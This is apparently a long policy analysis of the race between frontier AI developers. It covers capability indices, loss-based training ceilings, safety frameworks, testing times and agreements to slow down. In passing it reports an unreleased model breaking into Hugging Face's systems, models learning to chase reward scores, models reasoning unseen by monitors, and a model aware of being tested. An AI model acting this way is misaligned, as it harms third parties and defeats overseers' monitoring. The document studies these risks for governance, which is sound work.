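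Each model gets a capability, C. Each test gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known results. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. If the difficulty were 120, models at 150 and 160 would both score more than 99%, so the test would do little to separate them. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that the method can score a model from any subset of the tests, so developers don't all have to run the same ones.

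The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. A rise from 165 to 170 may be a bigger or smaller improvement than a rise from 125 to 130. The index can still be used to rank models, but not to show that one advance was twice as large as another.

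The scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's figures, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That range is wider than the five-point gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's records in November, although errors that affect both companies' models in the same way would partly cancel out. Scores also depend on which tests are included. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes internal tests, and Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on that version but 174 on Epoch AI's. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

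### Turning points into months

A gap in points is easier to understand as a length of time. Up to February 2026, Anthropic's best scores on its own version of the index rose by about 13.6 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point gap is about 4.4 months (5/13.6 of a year).

But the rate changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, speeding up in April 2024. METR then estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled since October 2025. At 26 points a year, the same 5-point gap is only about 2.3 months. The public records roughly match the faster rate. They rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, or about 27 points a year. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in, so a comparison between two dates can be off by a point or so.

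Anthropic was therefore probably between two and four and a half months ahead of OpenAI in November. Its eight-point lead over Google probably amounted to between about four and seven months.

### China and open-weight models

Another way to estimate a gap is to find when the leader first reached the follower's score, which doesn't require any assumption about the rate. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese developer Moonshot on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. The first American model to beat that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. By this method, China was 4.4 months behind. The lag would be just under three months if Kimi K3's true score were at the top of its confidence interval, and about seven months if it were at the bottom.

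Kimi K3 was also the best open-weight model, so the gap between open and closed models was the same 4.4 months. That is a little less than the six or seven months Mantell and Stewart estimated for cybersecurity alone.

Measuring the gap on the day the follower releases a model makes the follower look closer than it usually is. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese score was 153.6, almost nine points behind the American record. The release cut the gap to just over five points, but it grew again as American developers released better models. Politicians can therefore choose a date that supports their view of how far behind China is.

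Open-weight models have caught up faster with each generation, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and uses different tests for each. The time open models took to match the first closed model of an era halved with each new era. Epoch AI's scores show something similar for the first two eras. The first open-weight model to match GPT-4 arrived after 16 months, and the first to match OpenAI's o1-preview after four.

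But the gap has not shrunk steadily. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 came out about a month after the first closed model with a higher score. Open models were further behind by that measure when Kimi K3 appeared 18 months later. Cloutier and colleagues explain this as a cycle in which a leading company makes a breakthrough, then its rivals work out what it did and close the gap. If they are right, a follower that looks far behind just after a breakthrough may be close again within months.

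### OpenAI's proposal for a common ceiling

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining loss, a measure that companies had mostly kept secret. Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. If a model gives the token that comes next a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A higher probability means a lower loss. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss.

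In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this simple training, and that later techniques mainly put it to use. OpenAI tested 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This means the probability a model typically gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

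Pachocki proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Each would hold until developers reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

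OpenAI may be near that window. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. That rate is uncertain because it is based on only a few recent models.

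Loss has several advantages as a basis for a limit. It doesn't max out as ordinary test scores do, and it may be an early sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before later training teaches the model to act on its own. But loss doesn't show what the new abilities will be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

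Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss on each token. Suppose two models predict the same phrase equally well, with a total loss of 6. If one splits the phrase into 8 tokens and the other into 12, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but each company also tests on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. A common ceiling would need a shared test that nobody had trained on.

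### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses too. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. The most obvious is that it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good results, such as code that works. The table shows Kaplan's figures as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The capability scores use Anthropic's version of the index. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

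| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

Across three generations, Claude Sonnet gained more than ten points in capability with no change in loss. A ceiling at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Mowshowitz had made a similar criticism a few days earlier, noting that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

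Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would be too easy to evade. A developer could change the end of pretraining, or let the format of the test drift away from the training data, so that the loss looked worse while the finished product worked just as well. The developer would lose almost no revenue, because customers don't pay for a low loss. But a company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about its results.

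Kaplan's most contentious argument is that limiting only pretraining could make AI more dangerous, because companies would rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training exercises in that stage, and a mistake in the reward for one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan offers some evidence that better pretraining helps. Four Claude models that went through later training together scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from smallest to largest, in an automated check for misbehaviour where lower is better.

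That is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits. It covers only four models, all from one company, and the one that behaved best also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. OpenAI worries that as pretraining improves, models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to also improve the AI systems that do the monitoring.

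Kaplan is clearly right that loss alone can't show which finished model is more capable. It is much less certain which kind of training is more dangerous. The two scientists also disagree less than they seem to, because Pachocki had asked for other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. Based on public scores, a limit tied to the index would stop Anthropic first, so his preference doesn't obviously serve his company.

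### What unreleased models hide

Kaplan's charts included three models that Anthropic had not released. On Anthropic's version of the index, they scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, scored 179.4 on the same scale, so the September model was already better and the November model was 6.9 points ahead.

The gap between a company's private and public models can be larger than the gap between rivals' public models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's scale, only three points behind Fable 5.2, even though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's as the public gets them. It was almost ten points behind Anthropic's best private model. But OpenAI also had a better private model, with a loss of 0.732 against GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. Anthropic didn't know that model's capability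 score, and nobody outside the two companies could tell which was ahead.

Unreleased models matter for the race because a company can use them to build the next ones. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests several innocent reasons for not releasing it, including that it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to sell, or likely to speed up rivals. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July, which Mowshowitz thought was a long delay at the current speed of progress.

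Public scores also don't show pauses. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its top models in September. Someone counting only releases could easily have thought OpenAI was going as fast as it could.

Publishing private scores may not calm a race. Economic models give different answers on whether rivals behave more safely when they know each other's strength, though Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to keep. OpenAI's managers could read Kaplan's figures as proof that they are behind and must hurry, or they could find that their own private model is about as good and stop fearing that their rival has a secret lead. The figures would do more to build trust if both companies published scores on the same tests.

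### Time between releases and time for testing

One simple measure of how hard companies are racing is how often a new model takes the record. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 kept the record for almost a year after March 2023. A new record came every 66 days on average between September 2024 and August 2025, and every 44 days over the next ten months.

New records came more often, but the average improvement fell from 2.7 points to 1.8, so the record rose at about 15 points a year in both periods. Companies seem to have divided similar progress into more releases. Competition could explain this, since a company that waits for a bigger improvement spends longer behind its rivals. Updating an existing model may also have become cheaper. Frequent releases are better evidence of competition for customers than of faster technical progress.

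The time a company allows for testing, measured as the days between finishing a model and releasing it, is closer to what matters for safety. Outsiders often know only the release date. The number of days can also mislead, because 50 people can do more in two weeks than five can in two months, and some testing can start before training ends. Release isn't always the right end point either, since a model that helps with research inside a company may affect the race before any customer sees it. Kaplan supports a delay of some days between finishing a powerful internal model and using it to improve AI, so that the company can evaluate it first.

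### Spending and computing power

Companies' accounts show how much they are investing, though not all of it goes into racing. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of Anthropic's spending on computing for its models went to research and future models, and the other 20% went to serving customers. That suggests Anthropic is working hard on its next model, but research includes safety work, and METR could not check the split.

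Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every developer publish the share of its computing power that goes into making models more capable. Each company would log its computing jobs with details such as the chips, user, model and purpose. In their hypothetical example, capabilities research takes 66% of computing power in a company that isn't slowing down and 20% in one that is. They admit that companies could cheat on a simple log, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Companies would still have to agree on what counts as capabilities research, since a better training method might make a model both safer and more capable.

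The computing power used to train a single model is a worse guide to who is ahead. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, because better methods had greatly reduced the computing power needed. Laws in California and New York use that number to decide which models count as frontier models. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the front without ever training a model above that threshold. Large budgets still matter, because companies need computing power for experiments and reinforcement learning.

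### What companies say and what experts think

Another possible measure is how companies write about their rivals. In 2013, Li, Lundholm and Minnis counted how often words such as "competition" and "competitor" appeared in the annual reports of ordinary American businesses. They found that returns on investment diminished faster at companies that used these words more.

The same count would be hard to interpret for AI developers. OpenAI doesn't sell shares to the public, so it doesn't have to publish an annual report, and Anthropic had been on the stock market for only a few weeks by early December. Lawyers also encourage companies to list every risk in annual reports, so a warning about rivals can reflect legal caution more than fear. The private emails of OpenAI's founders are probably better evidence of what they believed. A careful study would compare what a company tells investors, regulators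 and its own staff in the same month.

Expert judgement can cover things that companies don't publish. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the largest recent exercise, for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The experts rated the severity of harm from 24 risks over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

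Competitive dynamics ranked second to dangerous capabilities, though both had an average severity of 3.49 after rounding. The study defined competitive dynamics as developers or states racing for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, and dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order of the two isn't certain.

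These numbers measure how much experts fear a race, not how hard companies are racing. How hard companies compete doesn't determine how much harm they cause. The categories also overlap, so if a company rushes out a model that helps someone build a weapon, the harm could belong under competition, dangerous capabilities or weapons. The experts also answered before the AI break-ins and public calls for a slowdown in 2026.

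The experts were more hopeful about competition than its ranking suggests. When they imagined that governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks, competitive dynamics was not among the five risks that they still gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Those five included dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power.

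## What competition does to safety testing and safety promises

To show that competition makes developers less careful, someone has to find a safety decision that would have gone differently without rivals. Frequent releases show only that developers compete. The strongest evidence comes from rules and explanations that the companies have published. Accounts of hurried testing are more alarming but rely mostly on unnamed or former staff.

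### What the rules allow if a rival is careless

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies if it finds them. Some frameworks include an adjustment clause, which lets the developer relax a requirement if a rival releases a risky model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause on responding to rivals. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. It sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area. It must first rigorously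 confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Two developers with this clause couldn't lead each other to remove all their safeguards, because neither could have weaker safeguards than the other. But a third developer with almost none could let both weaken theirs a lot, if they judged that the overall risk would hardly change. Some people criticised the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The clause resembles the Google engineer's 2023 argument that restricting one model achieves little when people can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. OpenAI's conditions make that argument more careful, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

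OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause, but rivals can also affect its ordinary decisions. When its safety advisers judge whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that they did.

Google's position is vaguer. It wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Google still acknowledges in the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely.

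Meta's February 2025 framework defines danger partly by whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique and release it without relaxing any rule. OpenAI's threshold for High biological risk is harder to weaken this way, because its baseline is the tools available in 2021.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

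Anthropic made a stronger promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards. The commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered releasing models as well as developing them. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if rivals made no similar commitments.

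Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic thinks every developer of AI that could dramatically speed up research should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful government couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development and check its models for bad behaviour. It writes of the industry-wide standards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

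In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them in public. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and the trust that chooses most of its directors must then approve the report. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

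Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no rival will have one soon. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thought it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can already make a strong case that it has contained that risk. Anthropic would then match their safety, delaying if necessary.

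That leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell. In November 2026, Anthropic didn't know how capable OpenAI's best private model was, so it would have struggled to find clear evidence that no rival was near. Since April, the policy has also included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic describes this addition as mostly a clarification.

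Much also depends on which models count as highly capable. Under the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under the July revision, models qualify if they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and looks set to accelerate further. A model wouldn't qualify if it greatly sped up research but other causes slowed progress by as much, because Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue.

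The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic can change the definition again as its models get close to meeting it. Mowshowitz still takes such rules seriously, but he no longer expects developers to follow them to the letter. He expects a developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model with care even if it crosses no threshold.

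### Competition's part in the decision

Anthropic openly blames competition for the change. It writes in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that an executive, whom Frontier Voices' *Competition* identifies as Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

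Anthropic's explanation for weakening its promise is the best evidence that rivalry has changed a safety rule, because a company that promotes itself as careful has little reason to invent it. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It acted on what it expected rivals to do, as in a stag hunt.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition when it announced the change. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but those results weren't enough to show that the danger was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also thought it might be impossible to meet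 some of the strictest requirements alone. It cites a RAND report's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

A developer with no rivals would face the same ambiguous tests and the same hackers, but it could wait for better evidence or better security without falling behind. So the reasons are hard to separate, and competition probably mattered more than a simple count of them would suggest.

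Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people outside the company thought Anthropic had broken its word. According to Frontier Voices, Chris Painter of METR described the change as a move into "triage mode" and worried that danger could now build up without any single moment that set off an alarm. Anthropic could fairly reply that keeping a promise it didn't expect to honour would have been misleading, but rivals now have less reason to believe its next promise.

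### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a reasoning model, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. The newspaper talked to eight people who knew about the testing, and its sources blamed competitive pressure. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

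OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When it published its new framework a few days later, it said it was improving models more often and had built automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence". Every model covered by the framework goes through these tests, but experts examine only some models in more depth.

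OpenAI therefore agrees that it changed its testing to suit more frequent releases. The dispute is over whether testers missed anything as a result. The drop from six months to under a week could exaggerate the change, since testers in 2023 had fewer ready-made tests and OpenAI may have tested earlier versions of o3. But unless their tools have become much better, testers given a week will miss faults that take two months to find.

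Several companies also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its safety report about three weeks later. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its report in August. Late reports are weaker evidence than the Financial Times account, because a company may finish its tests on time and be slow to write them up. OpenAI did, however, publish a *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model.

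Former employees have complained too. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, left in May 2024 and said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also quotes a safety researcher who left OpenAI later and warned that even if one laboratory wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up." Leike's remark is direct testimony about OpenAI's priorities but doesn't mention rivals. The other researcher described competitive pressure but didn't identify a decision it changed. People who resign in protest may be unusually critical, although staff who own shares have a reason to keep quiet.

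### When developers held back

Developers sometimes accept delays even when rivals are close behind. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic may have given up less by keeping Model 2 for internal use, since that model scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's capability index.

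OpenAI has described its delays in more detail. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

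Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

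This is fairly good evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down without knowing that its rivals will do the same. But OpenAI stopped only part of its work, and did so just after a serious accident. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the training it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. Either competition or a failure to see the danger might explain that gap.

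OpenAI's safety framework also lagged behind its model. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI released the model two days later. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI did set stricter requirements, and it let work that met them continue. Outsiders can't tell whether it chose those requirements because they were sufficient or because it could meet them quickly.

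OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. A limited release like this can cost a company less than a delay, because the company can start earning money from the model while restricting its most dangerous abilities.

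### Did good practice spread?

If the race-to-the-top theory is right, rivals should have copied Anthropic, and many did copy its safety framework, at least in outline. OpenAI published its own in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks.

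OpenAI credits its rivals in footnotes, noting that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic says that some companies have adopted filters like its own against biological weapons, and that the frameworks helped to shape new laws.

It is less clear that customers, recruits and reputation drove this copying. METR had been promoting the idea to developers in 2023. Google published its framework four days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised governments they would publish one, so pressure from governments may explain some of the spread. METR's original proposal had also raised the possibility of relaxing the rules, suggesting that developers might sometimes continue if others were racing ahead.

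The race-to-the-top theory holds up less well when safety requires a larger sacrifice. Publishing a framework takes little effort, and a filter takes more but lets a company keep selling. A pause can make a company lose its lead, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before any rival had made it wait. Anthropic still promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a release to do so.

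OpenAI's pause in August suggests that developers don't simply copy one another, since Anthropic's retreat in February would then have made OpenAI less willing to stop. OpenAI probably paused because of the break-in and Astra's abilities. A frightening discovery of its own may therefore influence a developer more than a rival's good example.

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, which Felstead calls a demonstration of how laboratories can work together on safety. They tested only models that were already public, so neither could find a fault in time to delay the other's release. Felstead suggests that fear of competition law may have kept them from going further. The exercise shows that rivals will cooperate when they give up little by doing so, and copying has also worked best in those cases.

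### Separating competition from other causes

A company may test less often in order to test better, so fewer assessments do not necessarily mean less caution. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six because it had found that frequent rounds left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

Another of Anthropic's changes is harder to interpret. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by sophisticated employees. Eight days later it released the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that such thefts added little to the dangers in question, which may be true. But a company that needed an easier rule to meet a release date would probably have made the same change at the same time.

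Better records could help separate competition from improvements in tools or knowledge. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| What to check | If tools or knowledge improved | If competition was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Tests finished before each release | As many as before, in less time | Fewer, especially slow ones |
| Serious faults found after release | No more than before | More |
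| Testing time after a rival's surprise release | Unchanged | Shorter |
| A tester's request for more time | The release date moves | The release date stays fixed |
| When a rule gets weaker | After new evidence | Just before a model would break it |

Slow tests are especially useful to track, because software can't do much to shorten a laboratory trial with human volunteers. A surprise release by a rival is the closest thing to an experiment. DeepSeek's R1, for example, alarmed several American developers at once in January 2025. Researchers could compare models that were already in testing that month with similar models tested earlier, though they would have few cases and would have to account for newer models having more users to find their faults.

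Companies hold nearly all of these records. Even with full access, researchers might find that both explanations were right, since a company under pressure to release models more often has good reason to build faster tests. So they should also ask how the company used the time it saved. If automation lets testers do six months' work in a week, the company can spend another week looking for faults the old tests would have missed, or it can release the model immediately.

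## Agreements to slow down together

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because it expected its rivals to carry on. An agreement could let developers slow down at the same time, so that none falls behind. Each would have to trust that the others were complying, and in the United States the companies' lawyers would also have to be convinced that the agreement was legal.

### What an agreement has to do

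An agreement to slow down has to define what it limits, because otherwise no one can tell whether a developer has broken it. The limit could be a number, such as the ceiling on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, or it could depend on events. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes an event-based scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer stops working on it and the other developers are told. They pause work on similar models while someone investigates the danger and finds a way to reduce it. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

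That still leaves room for disagreement about which models are similar and whether the danger has passed. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

An agreement also needs a way to detect and deter breaches. Good inspection may be enough in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to slow down if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by racing even if the others slow down, so the agreement needs a penalty as well. A government could fine a developer that cheats, or the other developers could start racing again.

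### When the threat of renewed racing is enough

The prisoner's dilemma from the two-developer example shows when that last threat works. Each developer gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. If they play only once, both race.

Now suppose they play again with every new generation of models. Each promises to be careful until the other races, and after that to race for good. Let d be how much a developer values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If it keeps the agreement, it expects

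3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which equals 3/(1 − d).

A developer that cheats gets 4 now and 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2d/(1 − d), where d is how much each round counts relative to the one before. Compared with keeping the agreement, cheating gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round. Those losses, weighted by d, add up to at least 1 only if d is 1/2 or more, so that is when keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating.

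Slow detection raises that threshold. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the cheat collects the extra point k times, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/2. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, d must be at least 0.71, and if it takes four, d must be at least 0.84.

A decisive final prize does more damage to an agreement. It lowers the value of the next round, because there may not be one. Suppose a developer would otherwise value the next round at 90% of this one, but thinks there is an even chance that someone will have won for good by then. Its d is only 0.45, so it cheats. The prize also makes cheating more rewarding. If racing against a careful rival is worth 10 instead of 4, d has to be at least 7/8 for the agreement to hold. And if both developers know which round is the last, they will both race in it, since no punishment can follow. Then they have nothing to lose by racing in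 the round before, and so on back to the start.

So an agreement that relies only on retaliation is easiest to keep while the developers expect to compete for years. It is likely to fail when one of them thinks it is close to a permanent lead, which is also when caution matters most. Promising to share the prize would help, and so would a penalty the winner can't escape, which in practice would have to come from a government. Even when d is high enough, restraint isn't guaranteed, because racing is still each developer's best reply if it expects the other to race forever.

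### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes, as the first step of its plan, that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

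In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei doesn't define unchecked progress or give a number. He admits that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need the government's support. In the third step, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and each side can check the other. The steps needn't happen in order.

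Amodei ranks possible global agreements by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement among rival countries to test models for dangers like these before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that this could make everyone much safer.

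The order is probably right, but it means the agreements most likely to happen would do the least to slow the race. Neither Washington nor Beijing needs to make biological weapons available to the public in order to compete. A speed limit would affect the race directly, but it would apply to work inside data centres that foreigners can't see.

Amodei compares such an agreement to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. But when the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers in 1972, which satellites could count, they didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted more. A cap on one part of AI training could have a similar effect. Anthropic's chief science officer warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning.

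### A standards body paid for by the industry

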